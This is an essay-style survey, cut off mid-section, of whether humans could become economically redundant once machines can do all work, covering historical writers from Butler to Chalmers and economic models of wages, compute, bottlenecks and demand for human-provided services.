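# Whether Humans Could Become Redundant to a Machine-Run Economy, and Whether Integrating with Machines Would Keep Them Relevant

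## The question, its history and the steps of the argument

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human redundancy is the possibility that machines could do all the work an economy depends on, so that the economy would no longer need people. Writers have worried about this prospect since the 1860s, and a few have looked forward to it. The worry is about political influence as well as wages, because a government that has no use for its citizens' work, taxes or military service has less reason to listen to them.

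People in that position might carry on in two ways. They could live as dependants, supported by ownership, transfers or protection rather than by work that others need. Or they could integrate, joining their minds to machine systems. Integration ranges from close use of AI tools, through brain implants, to brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. It is far from obvious that integrating would leave them with anything useful to do.

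### What a person can lose

People are functionally redundant when an economy or a state would run about as well without their contribution. This is a much larger condition than being made redundant in the British sense, which applies to anyone an employer lays off.

People often lose a job without losing their economic value. A typist who is laid off when her firm buys word processors may find work as a receptionist within months, because another employer still wants her labour. She loses her economic value only when no work she can do would earn a wage worth having. Even then she need not be poor, since many people with no labour to sell live well on rents or a pension.

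People have influence, or a strategic role, when rulers, armies and institutions need their work, taxes, service or consent. This influence is only loosely tied to employment. For example, a retired voter may have more of it than a migrant worker with two jobs and no vote.

Whether people deserve to live, or to live well, doesn't depend on whether they are functionally redundant. A newborn produces nothing and commands nobody, and hardly anyone concludes that newborns matter less.

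### Some economic vocabulary

A machine substitutes for a worker when it does her job, and complements her when it makes her work worth more. An excavator substitutes for ten men with shovels and complements its driver. The redundancy argument depends on machines that can also drive the excavator, repair it and build the next one. A machine-run economy is one in which AI systems and robots do all of that.

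The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and land. If a bakery has £100 left after buying flour and power, and pays £60 of it in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. If robots replace all its workers, the share drops to zero, even if the bakery sells more bread.

Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems, often measured in operations per second. If one AI bookkeeper needs a trillion operations a second (an invented figure), a computer that performs ten trillion can run ten bookkeepers, or one bookkeeper and nine other systems that each need the same amount. While compute is scarce, using it for one job means taking it from another.

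Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. This argument uses a demanding one, AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. A system that prepares flawless tax returns but cannot run a nursery or control a robot to fit a boiler does not qualify.

### From Butler to Moravec

The argument is older than the computer. Samuel Butler made much of it in "Darwin Among the Machines", a newspaper letter of June 1863 collected with his other New Zealand journalism in *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected this domestication to be kind, because machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and, above all, make new ones.

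Butler saw that the protection might end, because machines could one day develop reproductive organs of their own and humans were eagerly helping them do so. The letter therefore already describes both the strategic role of humans and how it could end. It closes by calling for the destruction of every machine, though this may not be meant seriously.

Two years later Butler took the other side. "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865) treats machines as extra limbs, so that a man's umbrella, his watch and the pocket-book that holds his memory are all parts of him. It describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. This is an early version of integration, but the extra limbs cost money. Butler argued, at least half in jest, that a rich man who can attach part of a steamship to himself is a more highly organised creature than a poor man who cannot, though he added that he did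 not mean a better one.

By 1872 Butler was gloomier. The 1863 letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon*, a novel with three chapters on the machines. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of the whole idea, pick out two points from those chapters. The first is that machines can reproduce as a group even if no machine copies itself, because different machines can make parts for others, much as bees help flowers to breed. A machine-run economy would presumably work that way. The second is that the market drives the process. People pay for better machines because it serves their interests, and the machines live off them like parasites. Once machines had made everyone's powers equal, natural selection would stop favouring the strong, and the human body might become vestigial.

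E. M. Forster took up the idea of the dwindling body in "The Machine Stops" (1909). His people live underground, each in a private room, and depend entirely on a global Machine that meets every bodily need and leaves them free to exchange ideas. They die when the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, is about bargaining power. Robots have risen against the people who run their factory, and the besieged humans discover that they have the same protection Butler described, because they hold the secret formula the robots need to make more robots. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that their sample, mostly English-language work by young white men, may lean towards dystopia, so the frequency of disaster in these stories is not evidence that disaster is likely.

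Butler, Forster and Čapek mostly treat humanity as sharing a single fate. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal dropped that assumption in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He suggested that if everyone had enough to eat, a minority of scientists, technicians and like-minded people, perhaps ten per cent of the world, might replace much of their bodies with machinery and move into space. Unmodified humans, those without implants, engineered enhancement or emulation, would keep the Earth. It might become a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never noticed they were in one. Bernal gave his general scheme of a transformed humanity, or something like it, about an even chance. He also mentioned a nastier possibility, in which there is not room for both kinds and the modified humans reduce the numbers of the rest.

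Bernal named two things that would slow the split. Science needs outside labour and must recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists feel they belong with everybody else. He expected both to weaken with time. The first is a form of strategic role, because the many keep their hold on the few for as long as the few need them. Bernal also thought modification was unsafe for those who chose it, since altering the body would change the mind in unforeseeable ways and might wreck the whole organism. He thought people would probably go ahead without considering the consequences.

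These writers leave out who pays whom once robots do the work. Moravec (1993) addressed this in *The Age of Robots*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that emulating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second, and he expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040. He expected them to displace labour so broadly that sharing out the remaining work would cut the average working day to practically nothing.

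Moravec argued that people could not sustain themselves by entertaining one another while robots ran the farms and factories. The entertainers' money would flow to the factories and not return, because robots would not buy entertainment. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that no one could afford. His solution was for shareholders to keep collecting and spending dividends, and for the majority to vote to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension from an ever earlier age. He called the vote one of the very few advantages humans would retain.

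In Moravec's scenario, anyone could become a machine, but they would have to give up their legal standing as a human being, including the vote and the subsidised income, and leave the Earth with a severance payment. They would therefore gain their freedom but lose their place in the old economy, which is nearly the opposite of staying relevant to it. Moravec's dates deserve little weight, since he expected general-purpose robots in factories and offices between 2000 and 2010, but his account of what people would gain and lose does not depend on them.

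### Chalmers's four options

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asked what place people would have in a world with superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He wrote that there seem to be four options: "extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration."

He dismissed extinction in a sentence, as obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. He was more careful elsewhere in the paper, where he allowed that there is a case that replacing humans wholesale would be good from a neutral point of view, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. That is a claim about moral worth, and it rests on a premise that no fact about the economy could establish.

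Under isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one or both sides live in a virtual world. This at least keeps people alive, but Chalmers thought many would see it as an unattractive kind of cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere.

Inferiority means that people share a world with machines that are superior to them. He doubted that this would work, because the machines would run so much faster than people, and he thought it could leave human lives without significance. The option would look better if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he still much preferred a world in which people and machines were peers.

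That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and then enhancing the emulations. Chalmers also favored this option because systems that start from human beings would probably keep basic human values, and their faults would at least be familiar. He granted that the moral case was less clear than the selfish one, since someone might prefer to create an objectively better species. He also thought that keeping pace would probably mean giving up the biological brain eventually, and he spent much of the paper on whether the person would survive that.

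Chalmers prefers integration largely because he rules out the alternatives, and he wants to preserve humans' standing and significance. He does not argue that anyone would need the integrated humans. A person can be the peer of someone who has no use for them, so a reader can accept everything Chalmers says for integration and still doubt that it would keep humans from becoming economically redundant.

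Chalmers came closer to that worry in a later reply to his commentators. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could protect themselves as older generations do, with contracts that reward the young for loyalty. Chalmers answered that humans might not have enough to offer such powerful systems, and that the systems might have little incentive to respect human law. He added that much would depend on what the systems valued.

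### The argument in five steps

Put together, these pieces make an argument that someone could reject at any of five places.

1. Machines can do all productive work more cheaply than people. This is false if some job stays beyond any machine, or if a person remains the cheaper way to get it done. It is also false if customers want a human being as such, as they may with a priest or a footballer. Superior skill would not be enough to make the step true: a machine that outdoes people at everything might still be too scarce to use for everything.

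2. The economy can sustain itself without people. This is false if any essential link, whether mining, chip-making, repair or deciding what to make, goes on needing them. Butler's engines failed this test, and Forster's Machine failed it slowly. The step also fails if production cannot continue without human customers, which is the difficulty behind Moravec's full warehouses.

3. People lose influence once nobody needs them. This is false if influence can rest permanently on something else, such as votes, property, law or the values that designers build into the machines. Moravec relied on the vote, and on laws written into the robot companies' own software. Comfort alone would not refute the step. He pointed to the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers did much of the labour and citizens lived well, but that example concerns income and says little about power.

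4. They can then persist only as dependants or by integrating. This is false if there is a third way, for instance a self-sufficient community on its own land, which would be close to Chalmers's isolation. It is false in a grimmer direction if neither way is open and people do not persist at all. A shareholder who lives in luxury on dividends counts as a dependant, so great wealth is no counterexample here. If the shareholder also commands the machines, the trouble is with step 3.

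5. Integration would keep them relevant. This is false if the machine part of an integrated person does all the useful work and the human part merely comes along. It is also false if whatever remains useful at the end is no longer the person who went in.

Some of the steps can hold while others fail. Step 2 can hold without step 1, because an economy might be able to run without people and still employ many of them, either because they are cheap or because customers like them. Those people would earn wages, but they could strike without stopping anything important. If only step 5 fails, people can persist only as dependents.

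## What happens to wages when machines can do all work

Even if machines can do every job, there may be too few of them to do all the work. Economists who model a world with AGI therefore focus more on what jobs would pay than on whether people would have them. The wages they predict range from higher than people would earn without the machines to lower than the cost of food. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything besides compute and human labour is scarce.

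### A wage measured in compute

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives the cleanest version. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, makes two assumptions: that people develop AGI, with computers controlling machinery for physical work, and that compute, though finite at any moment, keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work he then writes

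X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the amount that people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute it takes to replicate one unit of human work. If α is 10, then 50 units of compute do the work of five people, and with three people working alongside them X is eight.

If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do the work. AGI, in this model, means only that every α is finite, which is a weaker condition than it sounds because α can still be enormous. Restrepo accounts for the human touch this way: replicating a therapist might take a vast amount of compute, enough to make up for whatever a machine lacks, and firms might then sensibly leave therapy to people.

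He then divides all work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as feeding people, producing energy, doing science and keeping order, has to expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. People value supplementary work, but growth does not depend on it. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics. The boundary would move with the tastes and problems of future people, so the examples are only illustrations.

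Restrepo proves that machines eventually work in every bottleneck, while some supplementary work may stay entirely with people. This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties gain from trade when each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other work. From that principle, we might expect machines to take half the bottlenecks and leave the rest to us.

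Suppose machines and people did specialise, with machines producing all the energy and people making all the deliveries. As compute grows, energy output rises a thousandfold, but the number of deliveries stays the same. The shortage of deliveries then limits the rest of the economy, and their price rises until some firm uses compute to make them. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's two-country example never required both countries to specialise. If one country is big enough, it makes both goods and sets their prices.

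People keep supplementary work because wages there are too low to make automation worth the compute, not because they are good at it. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo himself more cautiously calls it an intriguing possibility that much of today's work may never be automated.

### Why the labour share goes to zero

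Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other: more computers make each worker more productive, and wages rise with the economy. Once machines work in every bottleneck, the two merely add. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is what one more unit of compute produces and H is all human work, measured by the compute it would take to replace it. A worker earns the value of the compute she saves. She does best in whichever of her possible jobs would cost a machine the most compute, and no employer will pay her more than that, because he could rent the compute instead.

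In an example with invented numbers, ten workers each do work that would take 10 units of compute, and a unit of compute produces £2 of output. Each worker's labour is therefore worth £20. If the economy also has 900 units of compute, its output is £2,000, the workers receive £200, and the labour share is 10 per cent. If compute grows to 9,900 units, output rises to £20,000 and the labour share falls to 1 per cent, but the workers still receive £200.

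Better software does not necessarily lower the ceiling on wages. If every α halves, each unit of compute produces £4 and each worker saves five units, so her work is still worth £20. Her ceiling falls if her own work takes much less compute to replicate while other people's does not.

Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 (elsewhere in the chapter the lower figure is 10^16). At the lowest estimate, 8 billion people supply 8 × 10^24 operations per second. Their share of all compute, human and machine, is about 99.99 per cent when machines supply 10^21 and falls to about 0.8 per cent when machines supply 10^27. If each brain performs 10^18, people would still have about 89 per cent when machines supply 10^27.

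Compute must double about twenty times to grow from 10^21 to 10^27. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power could add ten more doublings, which would delay the result but not change it. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54, which would make the human share negligible on any estimate of the brain's computing power.

Using brain operations to estimate α is a simplification, though, because α is the compute needed to replicate the work, which may have little to do with how much computation the worker's brain performs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) point out that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Replicating a bookkeeper's work may therefore take far less compute than her brain uses, while replicating a therapist's may take far more.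 The percentages indicate how the share changes as compute grows, but they are a poor guide to when it will change.

Restrepo observes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI economy we would not be missed. Everyone could therefore have a job and still be redundant to the economy.

Wages can also grow in a second version of the model, where machines do the science as well and each discovery makes every unit of compute and every worker more productive. Wages then rise with knowledge, though output grows faster. Suppose compute grows by 20 per cent a year, and ideas get harder to find at a rate that turns this into 10 per cent technological progress. Wages would grow by about 10 per cent a year and output by 30, so workers' share of income would fall towards zero even as their pay rose.

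### Can total wages fall?

Restrepo argues that total wages could not fall below their pre-AGI level. Suppose 1 per cent of the workforce produced £1 million before AGI, but the same people add only £800,000 to output afterwards. They could move to a zone without AGI, work as before and produce £1 million again, which would raise total output by £200,000. But in competitive markets, people have already made every change that raises output, so these workers must be adding at least £1 million where they are, even if nobody ever builds such a zone.

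The proof assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. A zone that farms the old way also needs land and fuel, and the AGI economy may have more profitable uses for both. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if output depends on other finite resources. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

He also argues that even if wages fell, the sum of wages and the income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor." This is true of people taken together, but a tenant farmer would lose from both lower wages and higher rent, even though his landlord gained more than he lost.

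In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a different problem, which is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all. Today's economy is already partly automated, and workers benefit from that, so the theorem doesn't show whether they would gain from moving to full automation.

Korinek and Suh model automation by ranking tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking, and only people can do the rest. At the start, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks and labour receives 66 per cent of income. Their parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 units of output, compared with 0.5 under full automation.

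If we set automation to zero in the same equations, the wage is also 0.5. So workers would end up earning the same as if nobody had ever automated anything, which is consistent with Restrepo's theorem. They would still earn nearly two-thirds less than they did at the start.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute could ever replace an athlete, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle. They concede that this helps Restrepo's critics very little, because machines don't have to do every kind of work for output to grow without limit, and sport is unlikely to be one of the kinds they must do.

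Their objection to constant returns to scale is more serious. Restrepo assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output, but a shortage of rare earth minerals could prevent that, even with very clever machines. His production function also has to cover what people enjoy, not just what firms make. As people get richer, they change what they buy, stop wanting more of some things, and compete for goods that are valuable only because others lack them. They may also want to work for its own sake.

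The discussants also note that wages have tended to fall when automation takes over the most expert part of a job. They question whether workers would still be paid what they add to output if the owners of AGI firms had overwhelming political power. Every wage in this section depends on a competitive market, and people without economic leverage would have to rely on others to maintain it.

### Gradual and abrupt paths

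Restrepo describes two paths to the AGI economy. A court interpreter, for example, can translate forms, interpret telephone calls and interpret in court.

If compute is the constraint, firms know how to automate all three tasks before they have enough compute to do so. They start with the task that needs the least compute, such as filling in forms. Interpreters move out of form-filling over some months or years, and their pay falls during that time. It recovers once they have all moved to the remaining tasks, because the rest of the economy is growing and still needs them. By the time machines take over courtroom interpreting, the interpreter's wage has already reached the ceiling, so it doesn't drop suddenly. Total wages rise throughout, though pay falls for a time in particular groups.

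If algorithms, not compute, limit automation, firms can adopt a new method as soon as someone finds it, because the compute to run it is already available. Employment in the automated task falls at once, and pay may jump up or down depending on the size of the productivity gain. But automating an interpreter's last remaining task always cuts her pay, because she loses the premium she earned when nobody else could do work that firms badly wanted to automate. The incomes of two people with similar training could diverge sharply because a laboratory learned to automate one's work before the other's.

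Thompson and colleagues expect limited compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities to hold back others. They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, even though annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. They cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks that machines can already do. It found that in many cases people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

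I would not put much weight on the microprocessor series, which stops in 2018 and leaves out the graphics chips that AI mostly runs on.

According to the same discussion, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. Still, if compute did stop growing, the economy could settle into a state where people kept a substantial share of income.

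Unlike Restrepo, Korinek and Suh account for the saving needed to build the machines. They describe a race between automation, which makes labour abundant by shrinking the set of tasks that need it, and investment, which makes labour scarce again by supplying more machines for people to work with.

Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with capital making up about 82 per cent of units and workers the other 18 per cent, where a unit is one worker or the capital that does the same amount of work. If machines can suddenly do 90 per cent of tasks, the remaining 10 per cent cannot absorb all the workers. Some then take jobs that machines can also do, and earn only what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Since workers in this model can change jobs freely, everyone's wage falls to that level.

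| Korinek and Suh's scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
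| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output then grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the dates are not forecasts.

Workers fare much worse when the model includes a scarce input. If minerals or land account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automated research has the opposite effect and can raise wages along with everything else. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but do not model them together, so their paper does not show which would be stronger.

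### Hanson's falling wages

Robin Hanson, who suggested that people might protect themselves with contracts, had earlier reached a gloomier result. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) treats ordinary computers as complements to people and intelligent machines as substitutes for them. While intelligent machines are too expensive to build, wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough to be worth building, investors keep building them until an extra machine earns only what it costs. A human worker then earns the same as a machine, and her wage falls as fast as the price of computers.

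In Hanson's model, that price halves every two years. A worker whose wage fell at the same rate from £40,000 (an invented figure) would earn £1,250 ten years later. Meanwhile, the world economy's growth rate rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People's incomes could still rise rapidly if they kept a constant fraction of the capital.

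Wages hold up in Restrepo's model and crash in Hanson's mainly because the two models assume different returns to scale. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, meaning that doubling every input less than doubles output, so each new machine adds less than the one before. Restrepo assumes constant returns, and an extra unit of compute never becomes worth less than A. Hanson chose his assumption partly because it keeps growth steady enough to analyse, and he admits that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns.

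Hanson then lets machines take over jobs one at a time, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Wages can rise for a long time before they fall. In one of his examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in only four years, although this requires output per person to be growing by 22 per cent a year already.

He also found that wages still rise with the economy if people insist on having humans provide some services, perhaps for status, and those services keep a constant share of income. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if an economy could grow without workers, it might still pay them well, so long as machines are imperfect substitutes and abundant capital makes each worker a little more productive, though labour's share of income would be tiny.

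Hanson cited his own projection, based on past growth, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That has not happened, but he attached large uncertainties to the date, and the wage result does not depend on it.

### Does comparative advantage protect people?

The most popular reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Noah Smith illustrates this with a medical example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post that he republished two years later. Suppose a certain amount of compute can provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, five times the value of a human doctor's $200 appointment. If the same compute could do $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so it is better to use the compute for engineering and have the human doctor see the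 patient.

This is correct. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that Restrepo's paper could be read as a formal version of the idea. But the idea explains who does a job without guaranteeing that the job pays well.

Smith's example can be extended to a case where compute is so plentiful that the amount needed for one appointment is worth only $50 in its best other use. Patients can then see the machine for $50, and since the human doctor's appointment is a fifth as good, she can charge about $10. She may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, and she and her patients may both gain from the trade. But if her subsistence cost (the food, land, energy and shelter she needs to stay alive) is $15 for each hour she works, she cannot live on what she earns.

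Smith replies that compute will never be that cheap, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it. In Restrepo's basic model, this is only partly true. The value of a unit of compute stays above zero but settles at a constant. It keeps rising only in the version where machines do science, and only while the discoveries continue.

Smith claims only that well-paid work for everyone is possible, which is less than many of his readers supposed. He thinks it depends on limits on AI that do not also apply to people. A shortage of chip factories would be such a limit, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too and AI's owners might outbid them for it. In the republished version, he describes the post as advocating some sort of restriction on data centres. Because his argument relies on a law to keep machines from using too much land and energy, it hardly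 shows that the market alone would protect wages.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works through the pessimistic case. He uses a standard production function with labour, capital and land, and counts AGI as labour. Suppose the three inputs have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are invented but plausible values. If labour grows a thousandfold while land and capital, such as factories, roads and railways, stay fixed, wages fall by about 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold and only land is fixed, wages fall by half, and technology would only have to double productivity to make up the loss.

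So the danger in the near term is that AGI multiplies faster than everything it needs to work with. Barnett notes that the world's compute routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. Over the long term he worries about land and energy. Innovation may offset their scarcity for many years, but he doubts it can do so indefinitely. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

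Barnett also explains why hunger would not put a floor under wages. In pre-industrial economies, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If machines can replace the missing workers, wages do not recover. The floor becomes the cost of running a machine, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers do not come from the model. It seems right that the chance is higher over the longer period, because the case for a collapse depends on progress eventually slowing down and so gets stronger over time. He stresses that he is not predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

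### The horse comparison

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Machines had made horses redundant early in the century, and he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job. Hanson reports a version that fits his model better, in which technology first made horses more useful, by giving them carriages to pull, and only later replaced them with cars. Horses' prospects would have looked good during the first few decades of carriages.

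Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, as Smith says, but their numbers still fell precipitously once motor vehicles arrived. Their food had become cheaper, but urban land for stables and the human time needed to look after them became too valuable to use on horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the horses that remain are mostly there because people enjoy them. In Restrepo's terms, they have moved into supplementary work, which has room for far fewer horses.

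The comparison with horses is a good answer to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living, but it has obvious faults as a prediction about people. Horses could not retrain or start a business. They were also property, so their owners decided whether their work was worth the cost of keeping them, and they had no savings to live on if it was not.

Horses also owned no shares in the motor companies and could not vote to tax them. Many people have both dividends and the vote, the protections Moravec counted on. Neither depends on being useful, but people have them in very unequal amounts. Someone with no capital, no land and no vote that counts would be much closer to the horse's position.

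## Work that may still need people, and how much does so in 2026

Dividends and votes can protect people who are no longer useful, but people may always be useful. There could be essential jobs that no machine can do, customers could insist on a human, or the law could require one.

### Essential jobs that machines cannot do

If machines could do every job except one that the economy needed in order to grow, the people who did that job would have a very strong bargaining position. Restrepo's model excludes this case because it assumes that enough compute can replicate any kind of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops that assumption for some physical jobs. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, can take a machine far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics.

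Bara writes output as

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where C is the amount of cognitive work, P is the amount of physical work, A is general productivity, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the economy depends on physical work. Machines take over the cognitive work, so C grows with compute. But if an essential physical job needs a person however much compute there is, the supply of people limits P. Workers then earn a constant share β of all income.

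Say β is 0.5. If cognitive work grows a hundredfold and the workforce stays the same size, output grows tenfold. Workers still receive half of it, so their pay grows tenfold too.

This only works if machines can't do the job at all, however much compute they have. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and the world's compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls to half. It stays there for about 80 years, until machines can do the physical work as well, and then falls to zero.

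Ten million is also the largest gap consistent with Bara's estimates. He puts language models at 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second and dexterous robots at 10^15 to 10^18, so the gap could be as small as a hundredfold. In that case workers would be protected for 23 years, or less than seven if compute doubled every year. A very high compute requirement would protect workers permanently only if compute stopped growing before there was enough to replace them.

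The constant share also depends on Bara's formula setting the elasticity of substitution, σ, to exactly one. This elasticity measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If σ were higher, the workers' share would shrink towards zero even though no machine could ever do their job, and if it were lower, their share would grow until they earned almost everything.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think it is much lower, and use 0.3 as their main value. Every task is then a weak link, because unlimited cement will not build a house if nobody lays the bricks. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy, and machines become infinitely good at all of them. Output is then multiplied by

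(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

which is surprisingly small for low values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in output from infinitely productive software work (2 per cent of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 6 per cent | 238 per cent |

These gains don't account for displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. Some presumably would, which would relieve the shortage there, so the true gains should be larger. The last column also shows how much the results depend on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with AGI.

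In Jones and Tonetti's long-run analysis, if people keep 5 per cent of tasks for ever, almost all income eventually goes to workers, because machines make everything else nearly free. Growth slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines eventually take over even those tasks, growth explodes and the owners of capital receive all income. If people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share of income can settle at about 36 per cent.

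Their examples of tasks that people will probably keep for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this view of bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, replying from the optimists' side in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones allows.

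A weak link can disappear even if no machine learns to do the job the way a person does. Farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and now use tractors that steer by satellite, without anyone having to build a robot that could swing a hoe. Similarly, robots may not need to learn to repair the wiring in an old house if machines can build a new house for less than an electrician charges for the repair.

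### Customers who want a person

For years, Starbucks has had the technology to make coffee without most of its baristas. It cut staff and automated more of the work, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the company to introduce what he calls the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value.

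Imas expects this sector to grow as machines make everything else cheap. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and workers moved to the industries that made them. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts between industries, and changes in relative prices for the rest. American households in the top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

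Imas has also run experiments on why people might never tire of human work. In one, with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some randomly chosen participants could not have it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed to them. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art and 21 per cent to that of AI-generated art. He concludes that AI makes an object feel reproducible, even when only one exists.

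These percentages measure how much people will pay for exclusivity. They don't show how much more a patient would pay for a human nurse than for an equally good machine, and nursing accounts for far more jobs than art prints do. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in relational categories such as care, education and hospitality. But hospitals can't buy machine nurses today, so hiring a human nurse doesn't show that they prefer one. Some unknown fraction of these jobs exists only because no machine can do them.

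Some evidence comes from businesses that face competition from AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey of small American firms in which 23 per cent had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. Firms that used AI frequently estimated that they were losing 7 per cent of their revenue because customers used AI instead of hiring them.

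The economist Philip Trammell objected to Imas's argument in a comment on the essay. He wrote that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on artisanal goods since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet people today spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI would speed up that invention, so what billionaires buy today may be a bad guide to what ordinary people would buy after a century of new products.

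Imas replies in the essay that he is asking a different question. He claims that spending and jobs will shift towards human services and that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour will keep its current share of income. Trammell seems right about the very long run, but performers are a narrow test. A parent who happily replaces a pianist with a recording may feel differently about replacing a nursery teacher.

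The preference for human workers could fade if people grew up with machine carers and found them normal. Even if it lasted, it might do workers little good, because customers would still need money to pay them. If wages had collapsed, most of the demand for human tailors and therapists would have to come from people who own capital or receive transfers. Most of these jobs would be supplementary in Restrepo's sense, so they could provide a good living but give workers little power over the economy.

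### Jobs that the law reserves for people

The law requires a licensed prescriber for morphine, a judge to send anyone to prison, and two pilots in the cockpit of a passenger jet. Such rules can keep people employed even if a machine would do the job better and no customer cares who does it.

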